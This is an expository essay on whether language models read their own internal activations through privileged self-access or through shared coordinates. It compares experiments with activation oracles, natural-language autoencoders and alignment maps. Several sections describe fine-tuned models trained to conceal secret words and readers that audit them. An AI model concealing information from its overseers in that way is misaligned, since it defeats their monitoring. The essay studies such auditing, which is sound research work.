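# Does a language model read its own activations by self-access or by shared coordinates?

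## Two explanations for a model that reads itself well

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through its layers until it can predict the next word. For years, researchers have trained small classifiers to pick single facts out of these lists. In a newer method, they give an activation to a language model and ask it in plain English what the activation contains. The model that answers is the reader, and the model that produced the activation is the source. The same model can be both, and this often works well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to explain its own internals generally worked better than training a different model to explain them, even a more capable one. This could be because a model has some access to itself, or only because its weights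 suit the activations they produce.

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes two copies of one base model, training copy A further on legal documents and copy B on cookery. A researcher picks a hundred words and records an activation from each of these sibling models while it processes a request about each word. The researcher then asks both models to name the word behind every activation. The correct answers, out of a hundred, are as follows.

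| | Activations from A | Activations from B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 70 | 50 |
| Reader B | 45 | 65 |

Each model does better on its own activations. "Self-reading advantage" could refer to either of two comparisons in this table, so a reported advantage is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. On A's activations, reader A scores 25 points higher than reader B. Reader A also scores 20 points higher on A's activations than on B's.

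Real siblings don't necessarily behave like this. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) ran an experiment with nearly this design and found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, so that each copy used a secret word internally without disclosing it, then trained a reader on each copy's activations. In the clearest condition, the reader trained on a given copy named that copy's secret word about half as often as readers trained on other copies did.

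### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the information at each position. Each block reads the vector it receives, computes an update and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

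An activation is that running total at one layer and one token position. Li and colleagues write it as $h_{\ell,t}(x)$, for layer $\ell$, position $t$ and input text $x$. They had other models explain the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model in which each activation consists of 4,096 numbers.

An observer can usually learn little from a single one of those numbers. The useful unit is a direction, which is a particular pattern across all 4,096. If some direction $v$ represents bread, the inner product $\langle h_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle$ measures how strongly bread is present at that point in the computation, and later layers can respond to it. A model's coordinates are the directions that its weights give meaning to. Training determines these coordinates, but the training objective doesn't specify which direction must represent bread, so two models trained from scratch will generally use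 different ones. Two fine-tunes of one base model start with the same direction and drift apart, perhaps very little.

For the invented case, the researcher needs an activation that represents one word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to get one. The researcher prompts the model with "Tell me about bread", records the activation at the token just before the reply begins, and subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". This largely cancels what the prompts have in common, such as being a request at the start of a conversation, and leaves mostly what concerns bread.

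### How a reader receives an activation

One method puts an ordinary token in the reader's prompt as a placeholder and replaces its embedding with the activation. Li and colleagues do this and then ask what kinds of input activate that direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a system that inserts the activation the same way. A copy of the source model turns the activation into an English description, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

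The other common method adds the activation a little further in. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a plain question, for instance whether the text behind the activations was positive in tone. At layer 1 of the reader they change the residual stream at each placeholder $i$:

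$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the reader's existing activation at that position and $v_i$ is the activation from the source. The fraction scales $v_i$ to length 1, and the factor in front scales it to the length of $h_i$, so activations from any layer or model have a comparable strength. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector rather than replacing $h_i$ with it because replacement made activations grow too large during training.

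A vector's magnitude matters a good deal when the reader has not been trained for the task. Li and colleagues tested an untrained reader at five scales, from the original vector to fifty times its magnitude, and kept the best of the five answers. A vector of 4,096 numbers also does not fit a slot in a model that uses longer vectors. When the source and reader differ in this way, they train a linear projection along with the reader. This projection is a matrix that converts the source's vectors to the number of entries the reader uses.

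Two features of these set-ups make them a weaker case of "reading oneself" in the everyday sense. First, most readers are specially trained, on about a million examples in the case of Karvonen and colleagues, so a model that reads "itself" is usually a retrained copy. Li and colleagues say they use "self-explaining" loosely for this reason. Second, with either method of delivery, the activation is an input to a fresh run. The reader and source share weights, but the computation that produced the activation is already over.

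### Self-access or compatible coordinates

Someone may read their own old shorthand faster than a colleague can because they remember writing it. Or they may remember nothing and be faster because they still use the same abbreviations. The invented table likewise has two possible explanations, self-access and shared coordinates.

According to the self-access explanation, model A has a way to get information about its own states beyond its ability to use the vector it receives. For example, A might contain a mechanism that represents what it has been computing, and that mechanism would work on A's states but not on B's.

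Representational compatibility requires much less than self-access. A's later layers were trained together with the layers that produced the activation, so they can use its directions without translation. B's later layers were trained with slightly different directions, so B loses some of the content. On this account, A needs no information about itself, and it would read another model's activation equally well if that activation used A's coordinates.

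Both explanations predict high scores when the reader and source are the same model and lower scores otherwise, so counting correct answers can't distinguish between them. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that a simple classifier could recover the secret word from inside readers that failed to name it. A low score can therefore mean that the vector lacks the information, that the reader can't use it, or that the reader has it but doesn't put it into words.

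Good evidence suggests that compatibility alone can give a model an advantage in reading its own activations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) took Pythia-1B, a small model with saved copies from many stages of its training, and decoded the internal states of one stage with the final readout of another. For states from later in training, the readout from the same stage or a neighbouring one worked best. The readout only converts a vector into scores for the next token, so it is not plausibly introspecting.

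Outside readers can also learn a good deal from another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained readers only on a base model's activations, and these readers could still extract secrets from fine-tuned versions of the model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reader built for a base model, with no further training, named the hidden word of a fine-tuned copy at 12% to 25% of the positions where all the copies were processing identical text. Translating activations can extend this to unrelated models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents small trained adapters that convert the activations of several model families into inputs for one shared reader, whose results are competitive with those of models explaining themselves. These findings don't rule out self-access in a given experiment, but they do mean that outperforming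 an untranslated sibling is only weak evidence for it.

The same ambiguity appears in the case for self-explanation. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024), an essay by the first author of the study of self-explaining models, gives both explanations as reasons to expect privileged access. Li argues that a model has direct access to its own computations while an outside explainer sees only what someone passes to it, which is a self-access argument. She adds that a model explaining itself can work in "the same representational basis", while an outsider must first learn an alignment, which is an argument from compatibility.

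### Three definitions of privileged access

A model has privileged access when it can get information about its own states that an outside observer cannot get, or can get only less reliably or with more effort. Researchers have developed three tests for this, and the invented table gives different results under each.

The most widely used test is whether a model predicts itself more accurately than another model trained on the same evidence. It was first applied to behaviour. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) describes an earlier result in which one model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Li and colleagues extend the test to internals, arguing that models trained to explain their own computations should do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Li adds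 that both models must have equal resources for training and for answering, and that the outsider must be able to see the target's inputs and outputs. Without the second condition, a model could pass by running itself and reporting what happens, which anyone with a copy could do.

Results on behaviour are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that models on average estimated their own output distributions better than other models did (p = 0.021). *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent own-model advantage. A Qwen explainer could beat Llama at explaining Llama, which suggests that general skill outweighed any inside knowledge, although another pair of models showed the advantage. The test has a different weakness for activations, because a reader can pass it through compatibility alone. If readers A and B had equal training, the score of 70 against 45 meets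 the definition whatever the cause.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party could use with equal or less computation and no special knowledge of the situation. They were replying to Comşa and Shanahan, who had proposed a looser standard under which an accurate report counts as long as the internal state helped to cause it. Song and colleagues give the example of a person whose temperature is taken during sleep and who, on waking, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer.

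Their own experiment was about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. Four models wrote short sentences and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They did no better than chance, or than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence.

This definition requires reader A to beat any third party that uses no more compute, not just reader B. One alternative is to give reader B an alignment map, a function fitted to translate A's activations into B's coordinates. Another is a plain classifier trained on A's activations, which takes very little compute to run. If any third party reaches 70 with no more compute than reader A, A's advantage doesn't count as privileged access. If none does, someone may still find a better one later, so an experiment can support a claim of privileged access in this sense but can't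 prove it.

The remaining definition concerns the source of the information. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require that a correct report depend on features of the model's hidden states that nobody could recover from the input alone. They applied this definition to experiments in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the embeddings of the input words, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the models, so the original success did not require access to internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) addresses the same problem in a test of whether models can control their internal states. It fixes the text the model produces and varies only the feedback, so the model cannot succeed by writing sentences with the right surface features. Success would then show privileged access,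 but failure would not rule it out.

Singh and colleagues call this condition necessary but not sufficient. Every computation in a language model runs on hidden states, so a model that labels a film review as positive is also reading its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues also want evidence of second-order computation, in which the model forms a representation about its own representation. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length would be accurate without monitoring anything. In the invented case, reader A sees no text that mentions bread, so the answer must come from the activation and the condition holds. It also holds for reader B's 45 correct answers, even though B can't be said to introspect on A.

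So the same table passes the predictive test but may well fail the cost test. It also meets the input condition, but in a way that does not distinguish A from B. Whether compatibility should itself count as a kind of privileged access is disputed.

### Four ways own and sibling activations can differ

Comparing 70 with 45 also assumes that the two readers had equally good material and the same conditions, but these may have differed in any of four ways.

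Decodability is how accurately a separately trained classifier recovers a given property from the activation. Even a very capable reader can't recover information that the activation doesn't contain.

Reconstruction is how closely a translated or re-encoded activation matches the original. The match may be imperfect, just as a recipe translated from English into French and back may list the wrong amount of salt.

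Damage is how much inserting the activation disrupts the reader's ordinary processing, measured on its outputs. For instance, Lederman and Mahowald saw answers become less coherent as they injected vectors more strongly. When damage is high, a poor score is weak evidence that the reader can't read the activation, because the disruption itself could have lowered the score.

Format covers how the model receives the activation and how the experimenter collects the answer, including the layer, position, scale, number of vectors, prompt and answer options. It can affect a score even when ability is the same, just as a pupil taking a multiple-choice test will usually outscore an equally able one who has to write the answers out.

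## What self-versus-sibling comparisons have found

A self-reading advantage depends on which other reader it is measured against. Li and colleagues compared a source's own reader with close siblings and with more distant models. The source's own reader scored clearly higher than the distant models but barely higher than the siblings.

In their main experiment, they trained five models to describe the internals of a source model, Llama-3.1-8B. One of the five was Llama-3.1-8B itself, and two were its siblings. Llama-3-8B is the previous release, with the same architecture and very similar training, but without the later work on long documents and additional languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the source after further training to follow instructions in a chat. The other two were Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger member of the family, and Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from a different developer.

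The source model's own reader is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B, and it reads activations from the original, which stays frozen. Strictly, then, the reader is a very close sibling of the source. If a self-access mechanism produced its score, that mechanism would have to survive fine-tuning and work on activations from a different copy.

### What the readers had to describe

In training, each reader received a feature and learned to produce the short description of it in Neuronpedia, a public database. Features are directions from the large dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. Many features respond to one recognisable kind of text.

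Li and colleagues then tested the readers on three kinds of vector:

- 1,550 features that they had kept out of the training set
- full activations, recorded while the source processed ordinary web text
- activation differences, such as the activation for "Paris is the capital of" minus the one for "Rome is the capital of"

No reader had trained on full activations or differences, so those scores show how well its skill carries over to new material.

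For the held-out features, GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely the reader's description matched the one in the database. The other score needs no reference description. A simulator, which is another language model, receives only the reader's description $E$ of a vector $v$ and predicts how active $v$ will be at each token $t$ of a text $x$. The score is the average correlation between these predictions, $\hat a$, and the true values:

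$$s(E) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{corr}_t\big(\langle h_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle,\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\right]$$

A reader might describe a bread direction as "baked goods". The simulator will then predict activity at both "loaf" and "croissant", and the score will fall if the direction is inactive at "croissant".

The table below shows the main results out of 100, with standard errors of 1.0 or less. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The last two rows are baselines. One is the source model with no training as a reader, taking the best of five attempts. The other is a lookup that returns the description of the most similar training feature.

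| Reader | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
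| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

### A large lead over Qwen, almost none over Llama-3-8B

Qwen3-8B learned to describe the source's features fairly well, with a judge's score six points below that of the source's own reader. On full activations, it scored only 21.1, against 49.7 for the source's own reader. The simple lookup and Llama-3.1-8B with no training both did better than Qwen there. So most of Qwen's disadvantage comes from generalizing less well from features to other vectors.

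The source model's own reader also needed less training data than Qwen. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its final score, which was lower. Li and colleagues compared it only with Qwen in this test, so the result doesn't show whether a sibling would learn as fast.

Llama-3-8B, by contrast, scored within a point of the source's own reader on all four measures, slightly higher on the judge's score and on differences and slightly lower on the other two. The LoRA version of the source's reader beat Llama-3-8B on full activations, 50.6 to 49.3, a significant difference in a paired test. But Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only with full fine-tuning, so the fair comparison is with the fully fine-tuned source reader, which scored 49.7. Changing the fine-tuning method moved the source reader's score on differences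 by two points, while replacing that reader with Llama-3-8B moved the score by 0.4.

The judge's score is also too rough for a gap of one point to mean much. When a person compared 100 pairs of descriptions, the judge's preference exactly matched the person's in 64. In a manual check of 100 answers that the judge had scored at zero, only about 28% were plain mistakes by the reader. The rest involved poor reference descriptions, errors by the judge, or features too rarely active to describe.

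Results for the instruction-tuned sibling are mixed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored two to three points below the source's own reader on each of the simulator measures. This is the best evidence in the table for an advantage over a sibling, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also the only reader to receive its questions in a chat format. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the source, the instruction-tuned sibling scored 57.1 on held-out features and the source's own reader scored 43.5. They suggest that the abilities gained from instruction tuning mattered more than any slight mismatch in activations. If so, which reader scores higher in a sibling comparison can depend on how well each model writes descriptions.

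### Giving the 70B model a translation

Llama-3.1-70B uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the source, so it needs a projection before it can receive them. Li and colleagues tried two starting points for this matrix. One was random, which left the reader to learn the translation from the feature descriptions alone. For the other, they first ran both models on the same web text and fitted the projection $\Pi_\ell$ to make the source's activations resemble the reader's:

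$$\min_{\Pi_\ell}\ \left\lVert h^{\text{reader}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\text{source}}_{\ell,t}\right\rVert_2$$

The better projection raised the judge's score from 63.9 to 74.1 on features and from 12.6 to 33.8 on full activations. It closed 84% of the gap to the source's own LoRA reader on features, 56% on full activations and 39% on differences. Only the starting point of the translation changed, and this gave the 70B model no privileged access to the source. At least the part of the original gap that closed therefore can't be evidence of self-access.

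The remaining gap is harder to interpret. A linear map may be too crude a translation. The better projection had also already processed full activations from the same collection of web text as the test, while the random one had processed only features, so familiarity may explain some of the better projection's gain. Li and colleagues list Qwen among the readers that used a randomly initialised projection, although its vectors have 4,096 entries like the source's. With a fitted translation, Qwen might have scored well above 21.1.

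### Predicting what an intervention will do

Besides training readers to describe vectors, Li and colleagues trained them to predict what happens when someone interferes with the source model. The prediction experiments used only Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each reading itself and the other, so the only sibling comparison is the usual one between a model and its fine-tuned copy.

In activation patching, the source processes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", with a list of possible answers. The researchers replace the source's activations at one token, across a quarter of its layers, with the average activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of". They record whether the answer changes from France, and to what. The reader gets the sentence, the location of the replacement and the replacement vector, and must predict the outcome.

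In input ablation, the researchers add a hint, such as "The answer is B", to a multiple-choice question. The reader receives the question with the hint and predicts whether the source would change its answer without it, and if so, to which answer. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

| Task and reader | Source: Qwen3-8B | Source: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, Qwen reader | 64.0 | 41.7 |
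| Patching, Llama reader | 54.1 | 48.6 |
| Input ablation, Qwen reader | 83.4 | 56.7 |
| Input ablation, Llama reader | 58.1 | 63.8 |

On every source, the source's own reader beats the other one. The lead ranges from 7 points to 25. If we instead hold the reader fixed and change the source, Llama does worse on its own patching outcomes (48.6) than on Qwen's (54.1). The likely reason is that Llama's outcomes are harder to predict, since Qwen does much worse on them too. So Llama has a self-reading advantage in patching when we compare readers, and a disadvantage when we compare sources. (The same check is less useful for input ablation, because the wording of the hint differed between the two sources.)

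It is also doubtful how much of this involves reading activations. Li and colleagues retrained the patching readers without the replacement vector. Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes, more than the Llama reader did with the vector. Llama predicted 45.2% of its own outcomes without the vector, again more than the Qwen reader did with it. A fine-tuned copy of the source will tend to answer questions about capitals as the source does, which helps it predict the source whether or not it can interpret the inserted vector. Li and colleagues did not report how the other model performs without the vector, so we can't tell how much of each model's advantage in predicting itself depends on the vector.

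Input ablation inserts no activation, and a copy of the source can work out how it would answer without the hint. Qwen's 25-point lead is the largest in the table, and it concerns behaviour. Li and colleagues compare this task to earlier work on models that predict their own outputs.

The researchers take the three tasks together as evidence of privileged access, which they test by whether a model explains itself better than other models do. But on vector descriptions, Llama-3-8B, a different model, did just as well as the model explaining itself. They summarize those results by saying that a model's features are best explained by "itself and its variants", which is a weaker claim. They also attribute the pattern to similarity between the reader's activations and the source's, and found that this similarity generally tracks the scores. That explanation doesn't require self-access, so it supports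 privileged access only if such compatibility counts as a form of it.

### When every reader has a translator

If much of the gap comes from mismatched coordinates, it should shrink when every reader gets a good translation into its own coordinates. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes close to testing this with adapters. Each adapter converts one activation from the source model into 64 vectors, which replace word embeddings in the reader's prompt. The adapter first learns to make a frozen reader reproduce the text that the source had processed. Then the adapter and a LoRA add-on in the reader are trained together on roughly 950,000 question-and-answer pairs. A model reading its own activations also uses an adapter, so every reader receives its input in the same format.

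The test has 1,500 questions about short passages that the reader never sees. Some ask for a precise fact, such as a person's profession, some for the gist, and some for a classification, such as the tone or topic. For several sources, the researchers compared the source's own reader with one shared reader, Qwen3-4B. One measure, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order in the reader's answer. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B as the source.

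| Reader | Facts | Classification | Gist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.265 | 0.289 | 0.270 |

Results were similar for the other sources. A source's own reader almost always did better than the shared reader on facts, but the shared reader often matched it or did slightly better on classification and gist. Over all questions, Llama's own reader led by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.022). Gemma-3-4B's own reader led by 0.004, with an interval that included zero. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* therefore calls the two arrangements "largely comparable".

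The paper attributes the lead on facts to small translation errors, which can ruin a name or a date while leaving the general topic intact. This is plausible, but the readers also differed in size. The lead on facts was clearest for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, whose own readers are two and three times as large as the shared one. The overall gap was smallest for Gemma-3-4B, which is about the same size as the shared reader.

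Another experiment kept Llama-3.1-8B as the source and changed only the size of the Qwen reader. Over all questions, ROUGE-L was 0.274 for the 4B reader, 0.283 for the 8B reader and 0.296 for the 14B reader. Llama scored 0.286 when reading its own activations, slightly higher than the Qwen reader of the same size but lower than the 14B reader. The researchers report no significance test for either comparison, but the 14B reader did particularly well on facts and gist, so size could account for a good part of the lead on facts.

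The ties may also be misleading. Two language models graded a sample of the system's gist answers against the original passages and found only 8% to 16% at least partly right about the topic, and two readers that mostly fail will get similar scores. On classification, a trained reader could do fairly well even without the activation. Facts are probably the best test of the three, but the difference in size also matters most there.

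### Readers used on fine-tunes they never saw

No outside reader in that system was a sibling of its source. Evidence on siblings comes from auditing, where an auditor wants to know what a fine-tuned model has learned but has only a reader built for the original model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their readers, which they call activation oracles, on several kinds of fine-tuned model without retraining the oracles. One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The researchers asked each copy for its secret, recorded its activations while it avoided the question, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

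Another test fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people. Each model then processed only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and an oracle had to name that person's favourite food or sport from the activations. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model, reached 35%. The open models themselves could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly. The oracles' lower scores don't necessarily result from their being siblings, because the facts may have been absent from those activations. On a related dataset, even classifiers trained for the purpose reached only 25%.

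The oracles could also describe what fine-tuning had changed. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt and gave the result to the oracle, which had never been trained on such differences. An auditing agent used the oracle's answers to identify what the model had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice. The agent did as well with the oracle as with a specialised method that needs tuning for each case.

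The autoencoders in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* also worked on siblings without retraining. The researchers tested them on three fine-tuned copies of each of four base models. Each copy concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and the autoencoders' descriptions named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

An autoencoder's general bias toward mentioning the moon would not explain this, because at positions where the text was identical for all three copies of a base model, another copy's word appeared at most 2.8% of the time. At one position in a prompt asking for the secret word, the reader for Gemma-3-12B produced trivia on "the moon/planet" for one copy, word associations for "ship" for another, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third. The copies' activations had evidently stayed close enough to the original coordinates for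 the reader to interpret even the content that fine-tuning had added.

Neither experiment shows whether a reader trained on the fine-tuned copy itself would have done better. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with untrained readers and other auditing methods, and the autoencoder study did not train new readers for the copies because that would cost more than the audit. The fine-tunes were also narrow. A model that has had full commercial training may differ much more from its base, and a reader trained on the base may work less well on it than on these copies.

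### Distant models and siblings compared

Models have shown a clear advantage in reading themselves only when compared with distant models. Llama-3.1-8B's own reader described its full activations better than Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B did, and Qwen and Llama each predicted the effects of interventions on itself better than the other did. The advantage on facts in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is also over a model from another family, and much of it may be due to model size.

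The source model's own reader beat a sibling by more than about a point only against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which used a different prompt format. Llama-3-8B matched the source's own reader, and Gemma's instruction-tuned sibling beat its source's own reader by almost 14 points. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a separate reader for each fine-tuned copy, a comparison missing from the auditing work. In their clearest condition, the siblings' readers scored higher than the source's own.

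## How shared coordinates make a model's own activations easier to read

A distant model uses different coordinates from the source model, and this difference alone can make the source model seem better at reading its own activations. The effect appears even with two toy models that have two numbers per activation.

Suppose model P has the activation $h = (3, 1)$, and one of its later layers measures how strongly bread is present with the direction $w = (1, 0)$. The inner product is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 3$. We can build a second model, Q, by turning both vectors 90 degrees anticlockwise. Q's activation is then $h' = (-1, 3)$ and its readout is $w' = (0, 1)$, which also gives 3, so the two models behave identically. But they can't read each other:

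| | Activation from P | Activation from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of P | 3 | −1 |
| Readout of Q | 1 | 3 |

The correct result is 3 in all four cases, but each readout gives it only for its own model's activation. Both models therefore have a self-reading advantage, whether we compare readers or sources. This advantage involves no self-knowledge, because each readout is an inner product. P's readout would give 3 for any activation whose first entry is 3, whichever model produced it.

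### Rotating a whole transformer

The same thing works on a full-sized model. Take an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them ($R^\top R = I$). Replace every matrix $W_{\text{write}}$ that adds something to the residual stream, including the embedding, with $R\,W_{\text{write}}$. Replace every matrix $W_{\text{read}}$ that takes something from the stream, including the unembedding, with $W_{\text{read}}R^\top$. The stream now carries $Rh$ instead of $h$, and each block receives

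$$W_{\text{read}} R^\top (R h) = W_{\text{read}} h,$$

which is exactly what it received before. The model gives every possible next token the same score, even though every number in its residual stream may have changed.

Normalization layers limit which matrices will work. Most transformers rescale an activation before passing it to a block, commonly with RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length (up to a constant), which a rotation doesn't change, then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. Because the gains are tied to particular entries, we must first move them into the next matrix. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries, so the rotation must leave the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ in place, or we must move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices as well.

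Without normalization, any invertible matrix could be used to change the coordinates of a model's activations without changing its output, as long as the weights were adjusted to match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that RMSNorm allows only rotations and reflections, possibly with a uniform change of scale. The model's function therefore fixes the angles between its directions but not their overall orientation. Inside a feed-forward network, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, even a rotation would usually change the output.

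Mismatched coordinates do more harm in a real model than in the toy one. When an activation vector has 4,096 numbers, a random rotation typically leaves it almost at right angles to its original direction, with a cosine of around 1/64, so another model's readout would return little but noise.

### What siblings inherit

Siblings largely avoid this problem because they start from the same weights. When training resumes from a base model, its directions already have meanings that many layers depend on. Changing what a direction means would disrupt those layers unless they changed to match.

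Rotating the model as a whole leaves the loss unchanged, so gradient descent also has no tendency to rotate it. Training noise and optimizers that treat each entry separately can still cause some drift, but a small drift has little effect on the readout. If Q had turned by 5 degrees instead of 90, P's readout would give 2.90 for Q's activation.

Fine-tuning is usually short and narrow. It probably mostly changes when and how strongly the model uses existing directions, though it can also give new meaning to directions that did little before. Activation readers built for a base model could name words that fine-tuned copies concealed, which would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had rotated the coordinates a lot.

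Further pretraining covers much more text, so it allows more drift. New material, such as another language, may also require separate directions. In the Pythia experiment, readouts from nearby stages worked best on later states, which suggests that this drift is gradual.

A new random seed has different effects in fine-tuning and pretraining. In fine-tuning, it changes the order of the examples and the starting values of any added matrices, but both copies still inherit the base model's coordinates. In pretraining, it changes the random weights from which the coordinates develop. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying only the seed. They still had to fit a rotation between each pair of networks to compare them, and this left a reconstruction error of about 13%.

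The evidence on sibling models is indirect. If a reader interprets a fine-tuned copy's activations well, the coordinates have stayed close enough for that task, but we don't learn how far they moved.

Models in the same family don't necessarily share coordinates either. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that token embeddings in models of one family often have similar orientations relative to each other. This makes it possible to reuse one model's steering vector, which pushes activations towards some concept, in another model of a different width. But P and Q also have similar relative orientations without sharing coordinates. A family member with its own random start or a different width still needs a translation.

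### Maps that translate between coordinates

To fit an alignment map, a researcher runs both models on the same text and collects pairs of activations. Let $x_i$ be the source's activation at some token and $y_i$ the reader's activation at the matching token, with each model's average subtracted. If the models split text into different tokens, the researcher must decide which tokens match. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, pair each token with the other model's token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, the first one that ends after that character.

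Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best rotation or reflection:

$$\hat R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_i \lVert y_i - R\,x_i \rVert^2$$

The solution is $\hat R = UV^\top$, where $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $C = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. For the toy models, this would turn Q's $(-1, 3)$ back into $(3, 1)$, and P's readout would again give 3.

An affine map is $\hat y = Wx + b$, where $W$ can be any matrix and $b$ is a constant shift. It can also stretch or skew the space and change the number of entries. Ridge regression is a way of fitting $W$ that penalises large values:

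$$\hat W = \arg\min_{W} \sum_i \lVert y_i - W x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2 = C\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

Without the penalty $\lambda$, $W$ can easily fit noise, because it has almost 17 million entries when both models' activation vectors have 4,096 numbers.

| Map | Can undo | Cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotation, reflection, reordered entries | Stretching and skewing |
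| Affine, by least squares | All of these, plus stretching, skewing and different widths | Nonlinear differences, information missing from the source |
| Affine, by ridge | The same, with less risk of fitting noise | The same, and it shrinks content that varies little in the source |

Suppose Q also represented bread at double strength, giving an activation of $(-1, 6)$. The Procrustes map would turn this into $(6, 1)$, and P's readout would give 6 instead of 3. An affine map could correct this by also halving the first entry. If Q didn't represent bread at all, no map could restore it.

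A map's accuracy also depends on the examples used to fit it. Truong and Phan point out that 100 or 500 examples can't fully determine a rotation of 512 numbers, because the examples don't cover every direction. They rely mainly on 1,000 or 5,000 examples. By the same reasoning, a map between activations of 4,096 numbers needs well over 4,096 varied pairs.

How well a map between models works also depends on the kind of text. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using only Wikipedia and film reviews. They then applied a classifier built for one model to vectors translated from another. It sorted news stories by topic with 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 92% to 93% for vectors from its own model. For sorting questions by type, accuracy fell to between 58% and 66%, from 95% or more. Gorbett and Jana take their results as evidence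 that the relationship between two models is largely independent of the task, but the large drop on questions counts against this.

### How closely language models agree

Four recent studies measured how well such maps work between language models, or how similar the models are without a map. Their results depend heavily on which part of the network they examined and how fine a distinction they tested.

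Gorbett and Jana took one model's final activation, translated it with an affine map, and used a second model's unembedding to pick the next token. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5-7B alone answered 70 correctly and Llama-3-8B alone answered 58. Qwen's activations scored 68 through Llama's unembedding, which is better than Llama alone, but Llama's activations scored only 48 through Qwen's. A second run of the two translations scored 70 and 58, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Still, the translation clearly preserved most of what Qwen needed to answer the questions.

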